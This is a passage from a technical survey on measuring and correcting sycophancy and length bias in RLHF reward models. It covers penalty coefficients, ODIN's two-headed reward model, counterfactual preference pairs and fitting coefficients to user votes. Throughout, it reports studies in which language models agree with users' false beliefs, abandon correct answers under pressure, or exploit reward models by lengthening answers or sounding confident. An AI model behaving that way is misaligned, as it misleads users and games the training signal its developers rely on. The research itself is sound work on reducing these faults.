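Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the policy almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the policy becomes only slightly more sycophantic even when the reward favours agreement.

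When β is small, exp(β · r) is approximately 1 + β · r, and comparing m₁ with m₀ reduces to comparing average scores. Weak training raises agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average score (the mean-gap condition).

At larger β, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1.0, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 4. Corrections average 0.4, so the mean gap predicts that training will increase agreement. With a starting agreement rate of 30%, training at β = 0.2 does raise agreement, to 32%. At β = 2, however, agreement falls to 1%, because the multiplier for the best corrections is about 400 times the multiplier for agreeing answers.

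Similarly, under best-of-N sampling, the agreement rate changes by N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Agreement rises if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking.

### How comparisons create the gap

Training can only amplify a difference that the reward model already has. In the theory, that difference comes from comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues convert how often raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair into log-odds and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap between the two answers. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time in every pair, agreeing answers score 0.62 higher.

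Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat a correction 80% of the time, and the other 20% win only once in 500 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 64% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.13, so corrections score higher on average.

If Bradley-Terry fits people's choices only approximately, a small bias in the comparisons may not produce a gap in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues prove that the directions match if the average log-odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting preference rates, and all the true and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. With rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of 3 percentage points, the threshold is 0.33, so the 65% preference above would be enough.

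Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may like the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when raters judge answers to their own prompts, because they hold any misconceptions the prompts contain. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but don't test, that data from these raters produce more sycophantic models than data from independent raters.

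*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers graded how much answers agreed with users in three preference datasets, then subtracted how often the less agreeable answer was preferred from how often the more agreeable one was.

| Claims in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
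| All claims | +8.6 points | +10.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 points | +3.4 points | −2.3 points |
| Invalid claims from users open to disagreement | −3.5 points | +6.7 points | +4.1 points |

Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The second row fits the conjecture, but the third contradicts it. The datasets also differ in topics, users and models, so these figures can't show whether the conjecture is true.

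A proper test would ask each prompt's author and several independent raters to judge the same pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the Community Alignment dataset has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. At most one of each prompt's raters can have written it, so these ratings could show what independent raters prefer.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to replace human ratings with written rules or oversight by other models, but the resulting reward can still be biased. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a reward fitted to the Gemma model's preferences had a positive coefficient for sycophancy, even though the constitution guiding those preferences discourages it.

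### The smallest penalty that meets the limit

The limit requires the agreement rate after training to be no higher than p. Many policies meet this limit, including one that training leaves unchanged. Of these, Shapira and colleagues choose the policy closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce. This policy also scores highest on the original training objective, reward minus the KL term, among those that meet the limit.

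They prove that this policy is unique and that training on r − λA produces it. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−βλ), so the agreement rate after training is

p · exp(−βλ) · m₁ / [p · exp(−βλ) · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].

This equals p when exp(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ, and setting it to zero when training wouldn't raise agreement anyway, gives

λ* = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)).

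Suppose the agreeing answers to a prompt all score 1.0 and the correcting ones 0.4, with β = 2 and a starting agreement rate of 30%.

| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 30% | 70% |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| exp(β · r) | 7.39 | 2.23 |
| Share after ordinary training | 59% | 41% |
| Score minus λ*A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share after training with the penalty | 30% | 70% |

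Here λ* is ½ · log(7.39 / 2.23) = 0.6, which is the difference between the two scores. The calculation does not use the starting rate of 30%, so a policy that agreed 5% or 90% of the time would need the same coefficient to keep its rate unchanged.

The penalty changes only the balance between the two groups. Training still favours higher-scoring corrections over lower-scoring ones, just as it would without the penalty, so the policy can keep learning to write clearer or more helpful corrections.

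When scores vary within each group, λ* also depends on β. In the earlier example, where one correction in ten scores 4, λ* is 0.42 at β = 0.2 and zero at β = 2. A developer who changes the optimisation strength therefore has to recalculate λ*. At high β, the estimate depends heavily on the best answers in the sample. If only 1% of corrections are outstanding, about 53% of samples of 64 corrections will contain none of them, and the estimates of λ* from those samples will be too high.

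### One coefficient per prompt or one for all

The formula gives a separate λ* for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues expect calculating these to be too computationally demanding for large training sets, and the coefficients may not carry over to new prompts. They therefore propose a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief, chosen so that the average agreement rate doesn't rise. This λ has no equally simple formula, but raising it always lowers agreement, so a developer can search for the right value.

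The single coefficient gives a weaker guarantee. If a second prompt reverses the scores in the table, so that corrections score 1.0 and agreeing answers 0.4, ordinary training would lower agreement on it from 30% to 11%, and the average over both prompts would be 35%. A shared λ of about 0.15 brings the average back to 30%, but agreement is still 51% on the first prompt and 9% on the second. The improvement on the second offsets the deterioration on the first, just as safe answers can offset unsafe ones under a limit on average harm. Separate coefficients of 0.6 for the first prompt and 0 for the second would have prevented the rise on the first and left agreement on the second at 11%.

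### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps using quiz questions from Anthropic's 2023 work. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer by asking if it is sure.

For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for prompts in which the user challenged the model. Corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, so weak training would need no penalty.

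The two instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. The first told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which may have made its answers sound more confident or encouraging. The researchers didn't control for length or tone, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for style rather than agreement.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested other reward models for a related fault, switching from the right answer to a wrong one that the user suggested. The models switched in 12% to 87% of the cases where they had first favoured the right answer, depending on the model and the question set. An 8-billion-parameter model switched 20–37% of the time, compared with 34–60% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. Larger reward models may therefore be less biased, a pattern that Shapira and colleagues could easily have missed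 because they compared three unrelated models.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so some movement in the predicted direction was likely. It is more informative that a gap measured on answers written to specification also appeared among another model's ordinary answers. The researchers also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the checkpoint it started from, but they compared only one pair.

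They describe this part of their work as theoretical and did not train any policy on the corrected reward. The evidence that sycophancy penalties work comes from tests of other coefficients. The linear-probe penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a larger sycophancy penalty made three models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user said they liked it. Neither result shows whether λ* holds agreement at the starting rate in practice, or whether it preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty would.

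### Detecting agreement and false beliefs

The derivation assumes a detector that always recognises agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, a language model that also receives information about the user's claim, comes fairly close. On 299 answers that three of the researchers had labelled, it found all 131 cases of inappropriate agreement and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 168 answers. But results depend on the model used. When three models graded the same 28,402 answers, they flagged between 31% and 42% of them. The models agreed only moderately with one another, with a Cohen's κ of 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

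In the worked example with λ = 0.6, false alarms at the rate found in the 299 answers would only raise final agreement from 30% to 32%. Missed cases are more serious. If the detector missed 20% of agreeing answers, agreement would end at 39%, and the kind it misses would grow from 20% to 45% of all agreeing answers.

A developer also has to know which beliefs are false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort claims into seven types, including contested claims, unsupported claims and those based on religion or values, but the theory requires each belief to be marked as either false or not. In one of Shapira and colleagues' own example prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct. If a developer mistakenly marks a true belief as false, the penalty in the worked example cuts the odds of agreeing with the user by 70%, even though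 the user is right.

### Real data and real training

The theory assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. Under those conditions, only comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers to a prompt can create a gap on that prompt. Real models generalise from one prompt to another, so comparisons on other prompts can create a gap too.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OLMo-3-7B dropped a correct answer when a user challenged it. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO, although the researchers found no clear examples of giving in among the preference data. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen3 model had written the preferred answer and a small, much less sycophantic one the rejected answer. Training on those pairs alone gave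 a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%.

A developer who searched these comparisons for a bias towards agreement would have found almost nothing to measure. A better check is to use the finished reward model to score answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them, because the scores reflect whatever the model has generalised from other prompts. DPO, however, has no score during training from which to subtract λA.

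Training algorithms also fall short of the exact solution. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with users, but the model changed slowly because it strongly favoured disagreement at the start. The paper used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, in this case four. If a policy agrees 1% of the time, about 96% of such groups contain no agreeing answer, so neither a reward for agreement nor a penalty on it has any effect in them.

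GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) does this in a training method that includes an agreement penalty. This division makes the effective optimisation strength vary from prompt to prompt, but the formula for λ* assumes a known β.

### Accepting the starting policy's sycophancy

The limit prevents an increase in sycophancy but allows whatever sycophancy the starting policy already has. That policy has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models after each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine,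 by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The Tülu 3 model, for example, sided with users' opinions 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% afterwards, on a test where 50% would be neutral. Holding it to its starting rate would still have left it agreeing far too often. A limit on preference training also doesn't cover later stages. OLMo 3's score on the same test rose by another 11.7 points during a final round of reinforcement learning.

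The limit's effectiveness depends on the kind of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested whether OLMo 3 abandons correct answers to maths and medical questions when given increasingly forceful rebuttals, and found that preference training raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with eleven different challenges, and found that the rate more than doubled.

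Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that every pretrained model they tested already deferred to claims placed in the question. Dropping an answer after the user objected was largely absent from pretrained models but appeared in every model with further training. A limit based on the pretrained model would therefore restrict dropped answers much more than deference to claims in the question, while a limit based on the fine-tuned model would accept a good deal of both.

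A developer who finds the starting rate too high can put a lower target, a, into the same derivation. The coefficient becomes

λ = max(0, (1/β) · [log(m₁ / m₀) + log(p / (1 − p)) − log(a / (1 − a))]).

In the worked example, cutting agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 5% requires a λ of 1.65 instead of 0.6. The coefficient now depends on the starting rate, and the developer has to decide how much of this agreement is acceptable.

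## Removing the bias from the reward model instead of penalising it

Penalties leave the reward model unchanged. If it adds reward for length, subtracting λ_length · L cancels the bias only while the penalty matches that extra reward. The match is hard to keep because the relationship between score and length shifts as training changes the policy's answers. A sycophancy penalty also needs an agreement detector throughout training, which gives the policy time to learn to exploit the detector's errors.

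If the reward model gave no points for length, no length penalty would be needed. The developer would correct the bias once, before policy training, and wouldn't have to redo the correction whenever the policy's answers changed. Regression can subtract the effect of length from finished scores, but the methods below change what the reward model learns.

### ODIN's two heads

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with two output heads, each a linear layer on top of the same 7-billion-parameter language model. One head produces a quality score, r_Q, and the other a length score, r_L. Training minimises three losses together.

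The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

ranking loss = −log σ([r_Q(x, y⁺) + r_L(x, y⁺)] − [r_Q(x, y⁻) + r_L(x, y⁻)]).

This makes the heads jointly account for people's choices, but it doesn't determine which head does what. The second loss does that:

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L rises exactly in line with length and r_Q has no correlation with it. The length head is useful during training because it can account for the choices people made on length, so the quality head doesn't have to.

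The third loss is |W_Q · W_L|, the size of the dot product of the two heads' weights. It is zero when the weights are perpendicular, which discourages the heads from using the same information. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both the second and third losses, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to rule this out. The full loss is

ranking loss + λ_L · (length loss on both answers) + λ_O · |W_Q · W_L|,

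with λ_L and λ_O both set to 1. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, λ_O = 0 | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
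| Two heads, λ_O = 1 | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost disappears with little loss of accuracy, but the preference for longer answers mostly remains. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The accuracies in the table imply that the one-headed model favoured it in about 78% of pairs and the corrected model in about 73%. A likely reason is that ODIN calculates the correlation over answers to many prompts. A reward model can give low scores to answers on prompts that call for long ones and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, and this second comparison is the one that matters in policy training.

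In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar discrepancy when they retested locally weighted regression on five reward models. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

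### Comparing policies at equal length

To find out whether ODIN produces better policies, Chen and colleagues needed a comparison that long answers couldn't distort, since their judge, GPT-4, tends to favour them. They trained many policies with each reward model, varying settings such as the learning rate, the strength of the KL term and a cap on the reward. The grid for PPO had 324 combinations, not all of which they finished, and one run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs. They gave each policy a win score on 300 prompts,

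win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / prompts,

with the starting model as the opponent. They then plotted win score against average length and compared the best policies at each length.

At lengths of 210 tokens and above, ODIN's best policies beat those trained with the ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. The starting model's responses averaged 220 tokens. ODIN's lead probably doesn't come from comparing only the best policies, because the ordinary reward model had more runs, some with reward caps or length penalties, and so more chances of a lucky high score. Length penalties of 0.000001 to 0.001 per token also improved on the ordinary reward model, but by less than ODIN did.

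Eight students also compared ODIN's policies with penalty-trained policies of similar length, using 60 prompts for each comparison. They preferred ODIN's in every comparison, by the widest margin at about 260 tokens. On TruthfulQA, ODIN's policies scored 34.6–34.7% and the ordinary ones 33.7–33.9%. There was no consistent difference on three other benchmarks.

These results favour ODIN over a length penalty for a 7-billion-parameter model that is weak by current standards. They don't show that ODIN keeps answers short, since the policies in the human study averaged between 230 and 260 tokens, all longer than the starting model's answers. A developer who wants a particular length still has to choose among training settings.

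### A second model that absorbs length

ODIN's loss refers to length explicitly. Shen and colleagues instead train a second model that is too weak to learn much beyond simple patterns. They give it 560 million parameters, compared with the main reward model's 7 billion, and a higher learning rate. They also add random noise to its input, which obscures the words' meaning but not their number.

The method, called a product of experts, multiplies the two models' outputs, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Both models are trained to predict people's choices together, so the main model learns most from choices that the second model gets wrong. Suppose for simplicity that the two scores are added, that the main model starts with equal scores for both answers, and that the second model scores the longer answer higher by 2. If people preferred the longer answer, the gradient on the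 main model's score gap is only 0.12, because the combined prediction is already good. If they preferred the shorter one, the gradient is 0.88, about seven times as large. The main model therefore learns mostly from features other than length.

PPO made the answers of one policy, Alpaca, 34% longer on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts when it used the ordinary reward model, and 14% longer when it used the corrected one. Human judges preferred the policy trained with the corrected model 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Training on the second model's score alone made answers 33% longer, which suggests that the second model had absorbed much of the length signal. But the main models' correlation with length fell only modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30 in one case and from 0.18 to 0.15 in another, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not eliminate length bias. The second model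 may also absorb other simple cues, including useful ones, because nothing restricts it to length.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, use a similar second model but keep a length penalty as well. They correct process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. If r is the reward model's score for a step, b the second model's output and ℓ the step's length, the corrected score is

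r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · ℓ.

The penalty α · ℓ is included because the second model's estimates can become unreliable on unusually long steps. Developers have to choose α, c and two more weights in the training loss. The table shows average accuracy and length on two sets of maths problems when the reward model picks the best of 16 solutions.

| Correction | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Muggle-Math-13B |
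|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9%, 440 tokens | 48.2%, 445 tokens | 44.8%, 350 tokens |
| Length penalty | 58.2%, 398 tokens | 48.4%, 381 tokens | 44.7%, 328 tokens |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 59.2%, 369 tokens | 46.3%, 391 tokens | 43.9%, 320 tokens |
| CoLD | 61.5%, 258 tokens | 49.3%, 308 tokens | 45.9%, 276 tokens |

Shen and colleagues' method beat the plain penalty on solutions from Llama but lowered accuracy on solutions from the other two models, where the penalty made almost no difference. CoLD, the most accurate method for all three models, combines a correction with a penalty.

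### Separating pressure from evidence

For sycophancy, *Pressure, What Pressure?* (April 2026) replaces the learned preference score with a reward built from comparisons between answers. The aim is to train a model that ignores a user's status or insistence but still changes its answer when the evidence changes.

The researchers wrote 800 groups of prompts on maths, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two passages of evidence that point to opposite answers. A model first answers the question with each passage and no user pressure, giving two baseline answers. In the pressured prompts, a user asserts one of the two positions, speaking as a student, a professional or a Nobel laureate. With three levels of pressure and two passages, each group has six of these prompts.

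Five terms use a small language model's estimates of whether one text entails or contradicts another. In the table, y is the answer under pressure, b is the baseline for the same evidence and o is the user's opinion. The last column shows what happened when the researchers removed each term and retrained Llama 3.1 8B.

| Term | Calculation | Main effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance, R_p | 1 − contradiction(b, y) | Drift between low and high pressure rose from 0.031 to 0.155 |
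| Context fidelity, R_c | entailment(b, y) | Match with the baseline fell from 0.182 to 0.093 |
| Position consistency, R_pos | entailment(b, y) − contradiction(b, y), only when the evidence opposes the user | Difference between answers to opposite evidence fell from 0.421 to 0.243 |
| Generic agreement, R_g | 1 if the answer hedges, plus entailment(o, y) | Generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.287 |
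| Factual correctness, R_q | entailment(b, y), only in maths and physics | Match with the baseline fell from 0.182 to 0.152 |

The reward for maths and physics is

R = w_q R_q + w_c R_c + w_p R_p + w_pos R_pos − w_g R_g.

On the other topics, the formula adds w_q to the weight on R_p. The researchers chose the five weights through ablations and held them fixed during training, but the published formula shows them as letters, without their values.

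The values of w_c and w_g matter because R_g penalises agreement even when the user is right. Suppose the evidence on a political question supports the user. An answer that follows the evidence earns R_c, but it also entails the user's opinion and so incurs R_g. For this answer to score higher than a vague one that escapes the hedge detector, w_c must be larger than w_g. If w_g were larger, the policy would learn to avoid agreeing with users who are right.

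The ablations show that each term affects the behaviour it targets, but most of the measures closely resemble the terms themselves and use the same small language model. An appendix also gives different definitions for two of these measures, the match with the baseline and the difference between answers to opposite evidence, so those results deserve less weight. On factual questions, Llama 3.1's drift under pressure was no lower after training (0.031) than before (0.030). The initial supervised stage had raised it to 0.143, and reinforcement learning brought it back down.

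Tests with other kinds of pressure are more convincing. When users suggested a wrong answer to a quiz question, training reduced the rate of sycophantic answers by about 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, which is still high. Asking "Are you sure?" had little effect on these models even before training, and training reduced the rate by at most 4 points. On another benchmark, the trained model gave less emotional validation but was no better at questioning a user's framing or moral judgement.

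The reward also needed a rule about length. In an early version, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 60 tokens. These short, hedging answers all earned about the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. The researchers fixed this partly by giving zero reward to any answer under 60 words.

### Editing out agreement

*Pressure, What Pressure?* doesn't use a learned reward model, but a developer may want to keep one and remove only its preference for agreement. *One Bias After Another* tries this by finding the direction in a reward model's activations that separates agreement from disagreement, then removing it. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate of switching to the user's wrong answer fell significantly in 12 of the 20 cases, in one from 36.5% to 16.0%. In another case it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. A single direction evidently doesn't capture agreement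 in every reward model.

Other corrections have been tested on easier cases. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) all add a stock agreeing phrase, such as "Yes, you are right.", to some training answers and test whether the method stops the phrase from influencing the reward model or the policy. A method can pass this test by ignoring a few words at the start of an answer, so passing is weak evidence that it would handle an answer that agrees with the user throughout.

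### Training on counterfactual pairs

Another way to correct a reward model is to train it on new comparisons in which the rejected answer has the unwanted trait. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They started with preference pairs in which neither answer had the trait, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the reward model to score the original preferred answer above the rewritten one. They also mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

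To measure the effect, they made 100 test pairs for each trait, matched as closely as possible except for the trait itself, and took the majority view of three people on each pair. After the correction, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and their average RewardBench score was essentially unchanged.

| Trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
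| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List formatting | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

With 100 pairs per trait, the last three changes could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The original reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new training widened that gap. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal, since a developer who thinks people choose sycophantic answers too often would want the reward model to choose them less often.

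The overcorrection comes from how the researchers built the training pairs. The trait appears only in rejected answers, so the reward model learns to penalise it. For the model to learn to ignore the trait, the trait would have to appear equally often in preferred and rejected answers. The rewritten answers were also worse than the preferred answers before the rewrite, so these pairs don't isolate the trait as cleanly as the test pairs do.

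The number of counterfactual pairs therefore affects how much the reward model lowers its score for the trait, much as a coefficient would. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of rewrite against biases it found in a reward model, and checks each rewrite with a second GPT-4o call. This left between 528 and 811 targeted pairs, half the size of each model's training set. Changing that proportion could change the strength of the correction, but the developer would have to retrain the reward model to find out.

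### The coefficients that remain

ODIN takes λ_length out of the policy's reward but adds λ_L and λ_O to the reward model's loss. These are probably easier to set, because a length penalty can be too weak or too strong, whereas λ_L mainly has to be large enough to bring the correlation close to zero. Chen and colleagues used 1 for both without much tuning, and setting λ_O to 0 barely changed the correlation. However, a target of zero correlation may be too strict if longer answers really are better on average, and the developer can't relax it without retraining the reward model.

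*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids retraining by editing the reward model's final layer. It uses lengthened and shortened versions of answers to learn how length affects the score. The strength of the reduction still has to be chosen for each new dataset, but the method does this automatically, along with selecting which traits to reduce.

Removing bias from the reward model also requires someone to name the traits to remove. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one trait can push the policy towards another that also earns reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. When the model was trained without the penalty, accuracy and confidence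 stayed at their starting levels.

This experiment used a penalty, so it doesn't show that ODIN would have the same effect. ODIN's policies did slightly better on TruthfulQA. But a correction that removes only length leaves the reward for sounding confident in place. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found no measurements of the trained policy's confidence for any of them. Answer quality fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, including two cases they found by retesting.

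Making the reward model indifferent to length is a reasonable goal, since a developer usually wants answers to be as long as their content requires. Making it indifferent to sycophancy achieves less, since this would only keep the agreement rate where it started, as Shapira and colleagues' limit does.

A corrected reward model that scores harmful and harmless answers alike would not make the policy less harmful. If the starting policy gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous prompts, training would leave the rate at 5%. To bring it down to 0.1% at β = 1, harmful answers would have to score about 4 points lower than harmless ones. Counterfactual pairs could teach the reward model to make this deduction, but the developer would still have to decide how large it should be and check that training had produced it.

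## Which coefficients user preferences can and cannot supply

A regression on votes estimates how much people favour a trait, while a penalty coefficient sets how much reward the policy loses for showing it. Both numbers are in the same unit, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose users choose an answer that agrees with them over an equally good one 60% of the time. The fitted coefficient is log(0.6 / 0.4), or +0.41, and a reward model that has learned this preference scores the agreeing answer 0.41 higher. Subtracting 0.41 makes the two scores equal, so the reward no longer favours agreement but doesn't discourage it either.

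A developer might want the agreeing answer to score as if only 20% of users chose it, which requires a total penalty of 1.79. A target of 5% requires 3.35. In both cases, the votes account for the first 0.41. The rest reflects the developer's judgement that this kind of agreement is bad for users, and more votes of the same kind would not supply it. Subtracting the 0.41 is also a choice, since a developer who trusts users' taste could leave it in the reward.

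The same caution applies to the trade-offs that fitted coefficients imply. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* fits 115,396 Arena votes with a model that includes each answer's factual accuracy, which a language model graded from 0 to 10. A drop in accuracy from 10 to 7 lowered an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.29, while one standard deviation of extra length raised them by 0.39. The average voter would therefore choose the longer, less accurate answer about 52% of the time. Voters may really want this trade-off, or they may not have noticed the errors, since people who ask a question often don't know the answer.

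User votes are a better guide to the size of a penalty when the trait hurts the voters themselves and they can tell that it does as they vote. Length comes closest to meeting these conditions. Users often can't tell how sycophancy hurts them, and much of the harm from a harmful answer falls on other people.

### Length

Reading a long answer takes time, so a user's vote for one is some evidence that the content was worth reading. This gives developers a reason not to cancel voters' preference for length automatically. Suppose voters reward one standard deviation of length by 0.39 and a reward model rewards it by 0.60 (an invented figure). Preference data then support a penalty of 0.21, which removes the reward model's excess and keeps the voters' preference. The developer needs another reason to subtract the full 0.60, such as the expense of generating long answers or a suspicion that length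 impresses people who don't read to the end.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. A long answer can look thorough at a glance, but finding a factual error takes knowledge or effort.

A single length coefficient also can't identify the right length. If it is positive, the model predicts that a longer answer is always better, which is clearly wrong when a yes-or-no question gets a 10,000-word reply. To find an ideal length, the regression needs a second term that eventually outweighs the first, as in γ₁z − γ₂z², where z is length and both coefficients are positive. This expression peaks at z = γ₁ / (2γ₂). The peak differs between a request for a definition and a request for a tutorial, so each type of task needs its own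 estimate.

Developers could also ask people what they want, but how they ask matters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset. Participants said how much they valued seven attributes, including factuality, safety and helpfulness, then rated up to four models' answers to each of their opening prompts. The survey didn't ask about length, formatting or refusal language, but these were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures designed to match the surveyed attributes.

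The participants' priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict how much weight they gave to length, but their written comments did. Those who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A developer who wants to set λ_length from stated preferences should therefore ask about length directly.

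### Differences between users

A coefficient fitted to pooled votes describes an average voter. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates that voters' preference for length has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A shared coefficient therefore has the wrong sign for the roughly 9% of voters who prefer shorter answers. Voters are more evenly divided on other features. The average voter mildly likes tables, but 42% would prefer the same answer without one, and 46% dislike emoji. An estimated 16% put no weight on accuracy, although mistakes by the accuracy grader may explain part of this.

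The study treats each vote as coming from a different person, so some of the spread may come from the same person wanting different things on different occasions. But in PRISM, which follows the same people across several conversations, Chen and colleagues found stable differences in taste between people, especially for length.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, report a much larger divergence between individual and aggregate rankings. They took the 115 of 13,383 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times and compared each user's ranking of 20 models with the ranking from everyone's votes. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average rank correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo ratings, which change a little after every vote, the average was 0.43.

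A correlation of 0.04 probably understates how well the shared ranking predicts an individual's preferences, because each user cast few votes. These users asked an average of 59 different questions, so each model appeared only about six times per user. Even a user with perfectly average tastes would produce a noisy ranking from so few votes. The same votes gave 0.04 with one method and 0.43 with the other, which also suggests that noise explains much of the divergence. Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the correlations differ from zero, but it would be more useful to compare them with the correlation that an average voter would get from the same number of votes.

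The rankings also compare whole models, so two users with the same length preference can disagree about which model is best because they ask about different subjects. The study therefore doesn't show that a shared λ_length is wrong. It is better evidence that a few dozen votes are too few to work out one person's preferences from scratch.

The average depends on who votes. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (2025), Chevi, Inui and colleagues fitted the same nine style features to three preference datasets. A one-unit increase in friendliness raised an answer's odds of winning by 28.9% in one dataset and had no statistically significant effect in the other two. None of the nine features was significant in all three datasets.

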